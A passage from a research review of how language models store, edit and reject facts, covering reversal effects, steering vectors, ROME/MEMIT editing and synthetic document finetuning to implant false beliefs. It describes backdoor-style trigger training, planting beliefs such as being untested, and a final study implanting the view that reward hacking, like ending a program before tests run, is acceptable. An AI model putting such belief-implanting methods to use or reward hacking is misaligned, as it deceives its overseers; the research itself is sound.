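It is also compatible with the account of masked diffusion, in which training in one word order strengthens the link from B to A because the training hides A. The edit in the original direction taught the models only to produce the new B from A. The links from A to B and from B to A therefore appear to be separate even in diffusion models, and masked training strengthens both.

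Guo and colleagues also found that a question's wording affects how the model looks up a fact. In LLaDA's first layer, attention mixes the words that express the relation into the representation of the entity, and the next eight layers use this mixture to find the fact. An edit based on one sentence may therefore fail when a question words the same relation differently.

To fix some failures in a new format, a model only has to learn a new way to retrieve what it has already stored. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model on invented facts about 256 subjects, each in a sentence-like sequence. They then tested it on lists of bare pairs, in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon", where it had to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country. Its accuracy was close to zero.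 After finetuning on such lists for half of the subjects, it could also complete them for the other half. By contrast, adding reversals for one collection of facts did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash with another. The results probably differ because the lists still go from subject to attribute, as the training text did, so finetuning only had to teach the model how to retrieve what it had stored.

### What happens inside a model that reasons out of context

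The hidden-city experiment in the previous section seemed to require real inference, since the model had to identify Paris from scattered distances. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what such training changes in Gemma 3 12B. Besides hidden cities and functions, they used a task in which the model learned always to choose the safer option, or always the riskier one, from examples that never labelled the options as safe or risky. They then tested whether the model could describe its own attitude to risk.

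They finetuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices. They first tried adding these matrices to only one layer. On the risk task, training the best single layer worked as well as training all the layers. On the cities and functions tasks, training all the layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning. Training one well-chosen layer produced some on the cities task and a lot on the functions task.

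With only one layer to examine, the researchers could measure exactly what the finetuning added to the network's activations at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In both texts, the additions almost always lay along a single line. The finetuning had therefore produced something close to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations in one direction.

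To test whether this direction caused the effect, the researchers removed the extra matrices and added only the direction to the original model. For the hidden function $3x + 2$, this reproduced part of the effect, but less reliably than full finetuning. They then trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or outperformed LoRA on all of these tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the code name, such as "City 12345".

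Some vectors had a readable meaning. The words most closely aligned with one vector from the safe-choice task included "lowering", "cautious", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". The vectors extracted from the other tasks were not readable in this way.

Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already has a representation of caution, or of Paris, and that many parts of the network use it. Finetuning finds a vector that activates this representation, and the model can then use what it already knows. On this view, training identifies the city by adjusting the vector over many small steps until the model gives the right distances. When someone later asks about the local food, the model can answer as it would for any city it knows, without reconsidering the distances.

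If so, the model has learned a new name for something familiar and can use everything it knows about that thing, without working through a chain of deductions when it is asked the question. This would help explain why models can identify a hidden city but fail to combine two invented facts that don't connect to any familiar concept.

The researchers call their hypothesis "fuzzy", and some of their results complicate it. The vector learned for a city or function barely resembled the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name. Repeating the training from a different random start also produced quite different vectors. If each concept has a single internal direction, training can evidently get the same result with a different vector.

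They also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tested whether it could report having the trigger. A vector added at the same place every time still made the model behave differently with and without the trigger, probably by changing which earlier words the model attended to. But neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report the trigger, so this task does not show whether harder kinds of out-of-context reasoning need more than a vector. The study also did not include facts stated in words, like the description of Pangolin.

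The hypothesis suggests that a model should use a new term more easily if the term stands for something it already knows. If training links a new drug's name to the model's representation of insulin, the model may reject the claim that the drug raises blood sugar without having read anything about the drug's effects. The hypothesis also suggests that a test could mislead, because finetuning a model on corrections might teach it a general direction towards doubt, which would make it reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

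### What this predicts for a claim that names both terms

None of these studies explains how a model reaches a verdict, so the following prediction is an inference from them. A claim that names both terms lets the model start from the name, as noted earlier, and so use the weight that ordinary training strengthens. After ten steps on "insulin" followed by "lowers", the toy model gives these probabilities:

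| Claim | Probability of the second term given the first |
|---|---|
| Insulin lowers blood sugar | 92% |
| Insulin raises blood sugar | 3% |
| Glucagon lowers blood sugar | 25% |

A model that has learned only that insulin lowers blood sugar should therefore be able to reject "insulin raises blood sugar", even if it can't answer "insulin" when asked which hormone lowers blood sugar. It should have more trouble rejecting "glucagon lowers blood sugar", because it needs either a fact about glucagon or both the reverse link from the description to insulin and the knowledge that no other hormone fits.

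The results for the edited diffusion models offer some support. BAKE also asks for judgments in the reverse direction. Editing only the original direction raised scores on these judgments from 30.6% to 38.9% for LLaDA and from 18.2% to 32.1% for Dream, but did not improve answers to reversed questions. However, a form of finetuning that Guo and colleagues used for comparison changed the judgment scores by less than two points. The scores also measure how often a model preferred the new answer, which is weak evidence of whether it would reject a false one.

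Results from models that learned a new cure for an invented disease are evidence against the simplest version of the prediction. In the toy model, training on a new answer lowers the weight of the old one, so a verdict based on these weights would reject the old answer. The real models stopped giving the old cure when asked for one but still accepted it as correct. A model's verdict must therefore depend on something besides its answer probabilities, and a low probability for a false claim does not guarantee that the model will reject it.

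## Editing one stored fact and checking what follows from it

Finetuning on new sentences can change weights throughout a model, which makes it hard to tell why the model accepts or rejects a claim. Knowledge editing instead changes one chosen fact, so researchers can check which other answers change with it. If a model uses a stored fact to evaluate claims, changing that fact should also change which claims it accepts.

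### How an edit works

ROME and its successor MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. They treat the MLP block in each layer as a lookup table. When the model reads a name, the block multiplies a vector that identifies the subject (the key, $k$) by a weight matrix $W$. The result (the value, $Wk$) carries information about the subject to later layers.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. An unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and a three-step edit should change the completion to "English".

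1. Find the token and the layers that most affect the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Search for a value $m$ that makes the model answer "English" when it replaces the usual value at that token.
3. Change $W$ so that Darrieux's key retrieves $m$ and other keys retrieve what they did before.

For the third step, MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

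$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{edits}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other text}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_j - Wk_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum makes the edited keys retrieve their new values. The second protects everything else, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, give the exact solution. In a simple case, with one edit, a key of length 1 and other keys spread evenly in all directions, any key $k'$ now retrieves

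$$(W+\Delta)k' = Wk' + \frac{k \cdot k'}{1+c}\,(m - Wk)$$

where $c$ grows with $\lambda$. The edit therefore affects an input to the extent that its key overlaps with Darrieux's. Another person's key should overlap very little, but a question about Darrieux's birthplace may have much the same key as one about her language. The word "not" in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" makes no difference to the key at all, because a left-to-right model computes it before reading that word. Later layers can still take "not" into account, but they have to do so without help from the edit.

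Ye and colleagues measured how much edits made with MEMIT affected Llama-3.1-8B's answers to other questions. When they asked a different question about the same subject, the model gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one in 73% of cases, compared with 2% before editing. When they asked the same question about a different subject, this happened in 18% of cases, compared with 10% before editing.

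Three standard measures describe an edit's success. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalization is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of edits to Llama-3-8B, the editing method MEMIT scored 100% for efficacy, 94% for generalization and 86% for locality.

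These scores depend heavily on what counts as a success. Many studies count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would say something else. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared four editors on GPT-J, an older open model. On the CounterFact dataset, MEMIT came first with 86.6% when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. When each token of the new answer had to be the model's top choice, MEMIT came last with 31.2%.

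### Which consequences change

None of the three measures covers what follows from an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests this by checking six kinds of related fact. In the paper's main example, the edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of test | Example | Should the edit affect the answer? |
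|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| A fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| A route through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling? | No |
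| Unrelated facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and a third editor, MEND, on open models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that worked and questions about facts the model already knew. Even so, average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. The edited models nearly always gave the new fact when a question used another name for the subject, but they did much worse on most of the other tests.

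Writing the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. The researchers put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question and left the weights unchanged. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. On logical consequences of edits to well-known subjects, the score rose from 22.0% to 57.2%. This agrees with the earlier finding that models reason better with facts in context than with facts learned in finetuning.

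When a fact about a well-known subject was edited, the model was less likely to get the logical consequences right. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the score on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. Editing a fact about insulin would probably give results like those for popular subjects, since a model has learned many other facts that depend on what insulin does.

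The average over all six kinds of test can be misleading. When Pohl and colleagues searched the output for an accepted answer, an unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on RippleEdits, higher than all four editing methods. One likely reason is that some questions check that nothing has changed, which is easy for an unedited model. Searching the output also produces false matches. When they scored the answers token by token instead, the unedited model came last, with 35.3%.

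#### Editing a definition

The facts in RippleEdits concern people, places and works. *ConceptEdit*, a dataset from *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), comes closer to definitional knowledge. Its edits replace the definition of a category, such as "publisher". The model must then judge whether a former member, such as Victoria University Press, belongs to the category. A model that applied the new definition should answer no.

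*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that models edited with ROME usually still answered yes. The edit had changed the definition the model gave but not which things it put in the category. One explanation is that the model answered without using the definition. Its training data may have stated many times that Victoria University Press is a publisher, and the model may have stored that as a separate fact. If so, a model could also reject "insulin raises blood sugar" without using its definition of insulin, by using stored facts about what happens to patients who take insulin.

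Editing a definition is therefore a useful test of whether a model uses it, but the new definition has to clearly exclude the old members. If it doesn't, "yes" may still be a reasonable answer.

### Why some facts change together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that predicts which facts an edit will carry along. For each fact they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer more probable. They then measured the angle between the gradients of two facts, $x$ and $y$:

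$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is its answer and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that makes $a_x$ more probable changes the probability of $a_y$ by about

$$\eta\ \nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)$$

Both answers become more probable if the gradients point the same way, but the probability of the second hardly changes if the gradients are at right angles. In the toy model from the previous section, a fact and its reversal have a similarity of zero.

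On RippleEdits, the correlation between gradient similarity and success on related questions reached 0.85 in tests of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT. The points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even when the relationship within each is weak. The researchers also stress that they have not shown that similar gradients cause facts to change together.

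After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, the models also wrongly completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its denial were very similar, so raising the probability of one raised the other's almost equally. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models also tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for that wrong answer was more similar to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. When the edit and the question were in different languages, their gradients had close to zero similarity and the edit seldom carried over.

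Gradient similarity therefore seems to depend more on which weights two sentences share than on whether one implies the other. Strengthening a definition in this way could also make its denial more probable.

### Edits and the word "not"

Liu and colleagues tested negation on a much larger scale in October 2025. They applied nine recent locate-then-edit methods to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, making 2,000 edits for each of four datasets in batches of 100. They also made a second version of every edit, which taught the model a denial, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They asked each edited model to complete the sentence both with and without "not".

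The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave exactly the edited answer, such as "English", after editing with MEMIT.

| Dataset | Taught "is", asked "is" | Taught "is", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCF | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WCF | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

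A model that understood the edits would score close to zero wherever the taught sentence and the question disagree. But on MCF, a version of CounterFact, in 69.4% of cases the model completed "is not" with the answer it had just learned was true. The results in the last column are worse for anyone who hopes to correct a model by editing in a denial. After an edit stating that Darrieux's mother language is not English, the model would usually say that it is English.

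Liu and colleagues conclude that the methods find a shortcut from the subject to the new answer, much as an adversarial attack finds a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The edit's objective rewards the model for saying "English" but doesn't specify when it shouldn't. That fits the algebra above, in which the edit acts on Darrieux's key before the model reaches "not".

But Liu and colleagues go too far in stating that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. On WCF, another set of false facts, the nine methods gave the edited answer to only 4–8% of negated questions with Llama and 2–15% with Qwen. Liu and colleagues describe these error rates as usually higher than on the other datasets, but their results show the opposite for negated questions. MEMIT's drop from 77.5% to 6.2% shows that the word "not" strongly affected Llama's answers.

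It had less effect on how the model ranked the two answers. On the same negated WCF questions, the edited answer was still more probable than the old one in 80.3% of cases. The model mostly switched to some other continuation without coming to prefer the old answer, which would have been correct after the edit.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from editing. Some models may complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" even before editing, since language models often handle negation badly. The models that Zhang and colleagues finetuned on plain statements were about as likely to give the learned answer after "is not" as after "is".

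### Asking whether the edited claim is true

In their second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, rely only on its knowledge and reply with one word, "True" or "False". These are the results for MEMIT.

| Dataset | Qwen gives the edited answer | Qwen judges the edited claim true | Llama judges the edited claim true |
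|---|---|---|---|
| MCF | 93.4% | 37.3% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% | 32.8% |
| WCF | 58.0% | 13.6% | 60.9% |

The right answer is always "true" because every statement repeats an edit, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the model is guessing. On MCF, Qwen did not call the edited claim true in 62.7% of the cases counted, although it gave the edited answer to 93.4% of ordinary questions.

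The way the researchers chose those cases matters too. They left out claims that the model had not judged true or false before the edit, and claims that it judged true both before and after. With $N_{F \to T}$ for the number of claims whose verdict changed from false to true, and so on, the score is approximately

$$\frac{N_{F \to T}}{N_{F \to T} + N_{F \to F} + N_{T \to F}}$$

An edit that never changed a verdict would score 0%. If the model had called 20% of the claims true beforehand and the edit made it guess at random, the score would be $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 44\%$. Qwen's 37.3% on MCF is therefore better evidence of an effect than it looks, since the edit changed over a third of the verdicts counted in the score. Qwen may also have accepted more than 37.3% of all the edited claims, because the score omits those it had accepted all along.

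The test still shows that a model's answers and verdicts can be inconsistent. These edited models often gave an answer and then denied it, whereas Davidson and colleagues' finetuned models accepted both the old answer and the new one.

### Is the old fact doing the rejecting?

Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so a model that rejects "English" is correct. If it does so because it still stores "French", the edit has failed, but the model has used that knowledge to reject a false claim planted in its own weights.

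The old facts appear to survive editing. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues trained a mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero, using one set of ROME or MEMIT edits, and tested it on others. With MEMIT, zeroing 4.5–8.8% of the weights in one edited layer made the old answer more probable than the new one in 70–78% of unseen edits. The mask was not trained on these facts, so it could hardly have supplied the old answers, which must have remained elsewhere in the network.

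The measurements suggest that an edit produces an unusually strong signal at the subject, which attention in later layers then picks up instead of the old fact. Applying the mask during ROME editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%.

Certain prompts can also bring the old answer back. Xie and colleagues put text about the old answer, such as its Wikipedia summary, before the question. Llama-3-8B then returned to the old answer in 52.8% of cases after MEMIT edits, and in 72.5% after edits by AlphaEdit, a newer method that also fails the next section's tests of how deeply a model believes a new fact. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers built the test from cases in which such prompts had worked. Still, a model checking a document that mentions an outdated fact may return to that fact, even if its developers thought they had replaced it.

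The old fact can also interfere with reasoning. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) found that the more of the old fact remained in GPT-J after an edit, the more often the model gave the original answer to multi-step questions.

However, RippleEdits offers some evidence against assuming that a model rejects an edited claim because the original fact survived. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, and only 20.5% gave the original answer. In 45% the model avoided answering, and in the rest it gave a different wrong answer.

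Other stored facts could also lead a model to reject an edited claim. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, the model's answers about who wrote the book became confused. Dawkins's profession is a reason to doubt the edited claim, even for someone who has forgotten the real author.

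Or the model may simply lean towards "false", especially when told to be a strict fact-checker. Asking about the old answer and a third one as well, then comparing the verdicts, would help separate these explanations.

| What decides the verdict | "English" | "French" | "Italian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | True | False | False |
| The old fact | False | True | False |
| Both, without comparing them | True | True | False |
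| A habit of saying "false" | False | False | False |

Liu and colleagues asked only about the edited answer, so their results can't distinguish a model that still relies on the old fact from one that tends to answer "false". Checking whether 2,000 edits had damaged the model's general ability to judge statements would also require testing it on true statements about unedited subjects.

Even the pattern in the second row would leave some doubt, because related facts might support "French" without the old fact. A stronger control would erase the old fact while adding the new one, then compare the model's verdicts with those it gives when an unrelated fact is erased instead. If the model rejected "English" less often only when the old fact was erased, that fact must have contributed to the rejections. Researchers could also edit facts about invented people, for whom the model has no old answer.

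### Single edits in ordinary conversation

Ye and colleagues are more hopeful about editing. In October 2026, they reported that even after an edit with ROME or MEMIT, a model that reasons well can give answers that follow sensibly from the new fact, provided it is questioned in its usual chat format and can reply freely. They made one edit at a time.

For example, one edit moved the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The researchers then asked the model to name a famous food from the city Hughes comes from. To answer "cheesesteaks", the model has to combine the edit with a fact it had already learned. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for its use of the new fact, and the researchers converted the averages to a 100-point scale.

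| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

On a sample of 100 replies, the scores agreed closely with those of human raters. Ye and colleagues ranked the four models by general ability, in the order shown, and concluded that better models make better use of edits. That holds for ROME and MEMIT, but with ordinary finetuning and MEND, the smallest model scored higher than both Llama and Mistral.

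The 65.8 is an average of mostly very good and very bad replies. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies got the top score and 24.2% got zero. In one example that scored zero, a MEMIT-edited model stated the edited fact, then took it back and answered from the old one. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) calls this pattern of asserting an edited fact and then denying it "epistemic dissonance".

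Ye and colleagues also explain why editing a fact can't guarantee that the model will answer related questions correctly. Many different settings of the weights would make a model say that Hughes comes from Philadelphia. These settings may produce different answers to every question that the edit didn't include, and the edit's objective doesn't favour the settings that produce sensible ones. Which setting results depends on the editing method and on details such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in the search for the new value. When the researchers lowered MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01, the edited answer interfered less with answers to other questions. The adjusted version beat MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed to prevent that problem, on every measure they compared.

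Reasoning can supply consequences that the edit itself does not. If the model writes "Philadelphia" first, it can work out the rest from knowledge that the edit didn't change. In 81.3% of its correct answers after ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B went through the steps in order.

This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because the two studies gave the models very different tasks. One study made single edits and let the model reply freely, while the other made thousands of edits and allowed only one-word replies. Several of the methods that failed on negation also use the high learning rate. Neither study tested whether a lower rate, fewer edits or time to reason would help a model handle "is not" or judge whether a claim is true or false.

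The number of edits matters. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied a whole dataset of edits to Llama-3.1-8B one after another and tested the model only at the end. When the model had to write its own answers, it gave the new answer 1.4% of the time with MEMIT and 60.4% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit scored 91.2% under the more common scoring method, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token. On questions that needed several steps, AlphaEdit scored 7.9% and the researchers' own method, GLIME, scored 18.4%.

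Reasoning doesn't always make an edit work either. *CRANE* (2026) reports that existing editing methods fail on models that work with images as well as text and reason before they answer. The usual scores don't reflect these failures because they leave out the reasoning. A model might reach the edited answer without using the edited fact, or use the fact and then abandon it.

Asking the model for an edited definition again is therefore a poor way for a developer to check the edit. A more useful check would be to ask the model, in separate conversations, whether the new and old definitions are true, and then give it a document that relies on the old one. Ye and colleagues' results suggest letting the model write out the relevant fact before each verdict, though none of their questions included a false claim for it to reject.

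## Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

Researchers sometimes implant false facts in a model, for example to see how it behaves during a test after teaching it that nobody is testing it. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on thousands of generated documents that treat the false fact as true. The false fact usually contradicts something the model has already learned, so these experiments show in which formats the model uses that earlier knowledge to reject the claim.

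### How the method works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has five steps.

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which bakers use 450°F, with reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document that such a world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type, and then write the documents.
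3. Have a language model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put the same short tag in front of every document, without training the model to predict the tag.
5. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents, and finetune the model to predict the next token.

The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, and each fact takes about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. The tag and the web documents help keep the model from mentioning the fact in answers where it doesn't belong.

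The documents also need to vary. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from more distinct prompts. The model then did only slightly better on direct questions, but much better at using the fact in other tasks. Paraphrases similarly helped GPT-3 act on chatbot descriptions.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. "Belief" here means that the model acts as if the claim were true. The measure has three parts.

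| Part | What it measures | Tests for the cake fact |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly | Write code for a smart oven; estimate a bakery's maintenance budget |
| Robustness | Whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument | Find the error in a text that recommends 450°F; debate a model that argues against it |
| Internal representation | Whether activations for the claim resemble those for true statements | Apply a classifier trained on other true and false statements |

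The budget question is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers that could fit either. The scores therefore don't reflect how often a model gave an ambiguous answer.

The 24 false facts fall into four groups by plausibility. The cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends.

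| Group | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The last group says least about rejecting false claims, because the model has no stored account of the events to contradict them.

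### Prompts, edits and documents compared

The researchers compared synthetic documents with prompting and with AlphaEdit, the locate-then-edit method from the previous section. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and used the best one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description of the false world into single-sentence edits. The table shows whether the model went along with the false fact.

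| Test | Prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and other practical tasks | Usually, except for egregious facts | Seldom | Usually, except for egregious facts |
| Fermi estimates | Often | Seldom | Often |
| Critique of a text | Much less often | Seldom | Usually, except for the least plausible facts |
| Debate over four turns | Often gave it up | Seldom | Usually, except for some egregious facts |

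One of the subtle false facts was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered by a Dr Elena Marconi. When asked to estimate the income of graduate programmes in psychology and finance, both the prompted model and the one trained on documents cited this effect as a reason for demand. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention it. In a programming task, the AlphaEdit model calculated Fibonacci price levels, but real traders use those too, so this isn't evidence of the implanted fact.

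AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one object, while these facts were whole stories. Its failure here is therefore weaker evidence about how well it would edit a single short definition.

Prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. When asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

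*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the worry that a model trained on synthetic documents might only be playing a role. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but much less well when told to scrutinise its answers. It was also much more likely than the finetuned model to drop subtle and pre-cutoff falsehoods when a wrong answer would cause real harm, which suggests that the finetuned model was not simply pretending to believe at least those falsehoods.

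Extra reasoning hardly helped. The researchers implanted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. None of the methods for lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model switched between the false fact and the true one in at most about 10% of its reasoning traces. In some traces about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Reasoning can bring stored facts into the context, but here the first fact the model recalled was often the false one.

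### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Newton's law makes the force between two masses fall with the square of the distance between them, while the implanted law makes it fall with the cube:

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^3}$$

Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. After finetuning, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

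Finetuning had therefore not erased the knowledge the model needed to reject the claim. To calculate a force in a physics problem, the model can recall the implanted formula and apply it without comparing it with anything else it knows. When the model is asked to critique the formula, it has to judge whether the formula is right, and its older knowledge then affects the answer. The wording of the task determines which of the two conflicting pieces of knowledge the model uses.

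A model can also fail in the opposite way, by stating a definition correctly and then accepting a claim that contradicts it. In both cases, a test in one format gives a misleading picture of how the model behaves in the other. A developer who tested the gravity model only by critique would conclude that it knew the right law, and would then get wrong answers from its calculations. This case fits well with the argument in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* that models have a collection of tendencies to behave as if they believed something, rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

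The critique test has a weakness. In one version, the prompt tells the model that a different model "with some false beliefs" wrote the text, and asks what precisely is false. Because this implies that the text contains an error, the model only has to pick the least credible claim, without deciding whether anything is wrong. Documents in ordinary use come with no such warning. The texts in this test also all supported the implanted falsehood, so the results don't show how often the model would reject a text that stated Newton's law correctly.

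In another comparison, the researchers showed the model full descriptions of the false world and the true one and asked which was more likely. It seldom chose the egregious falsehoods.

#### Why plausible falsehoods escape

The same request for critique failed on the Kansas vote for the model trained on documents. The model objected to the text's account of a six-week abortion ban, but its objection was muddled and corrected nothing, and it then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the real error and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

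This is probably because the two falsehoods conflict with very different amounts of other knowledge. The inverse square law appears in textbook problems, in accounts of planetary orbits and in formulas that depend on it, and the synthetic documents can't replace all of these. The Kansas result was a single event that could have gone either way. The documents replaced the result along with the turnout, the margin and the legal consequences, so little else in the model's training contradicted them.

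The plausibility of a fact before finetuning also predicted how well the method worked. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. In a simple statistical model, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

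Implanting implausible facts also required more varied text. The researchers implanted the false claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. Trained on 40,000 different documents, the model expressed this belief in 80% of its answers to open questions. Trained on 2,000 documents, repeated to give the same amount of training, it did so in 50%.

By this reasoning, a false claim that insulin raises blood sugar should be hard to implant, because it conflicts with much of what a model has learned about diabetes. A false trial result for a rarely discussed drug would be much easier. One of the pre-cutoff facts, for example, was the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won a unanimous vote from US government advisers.

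### Warnings that did not protect the model

Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Some versions of the notice also listed the false claims. These warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false, so it could evidently reject a document when reading it and still learn from it in training.

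The model also learned about as much from documents that cited well-known institutions as from documents that cited invented ones or none. In the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 did learn to favour one invented news source over another, but its training text included a record of whether each source agreed with other statements.

Telling the model to pretend did keep it from adopting false facts. Slocum and colleagues finetuned it on conversations that began with an instruction to treat a set of false facts as true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed them. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it treats as true.

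### When a belief passes the tests but not later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that an implanted belief can pass tests of generality and robustness without changing what the model learns next. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before its tests run. The model then expressed this view when asked directly and in related tasks, and defended it when challenged.

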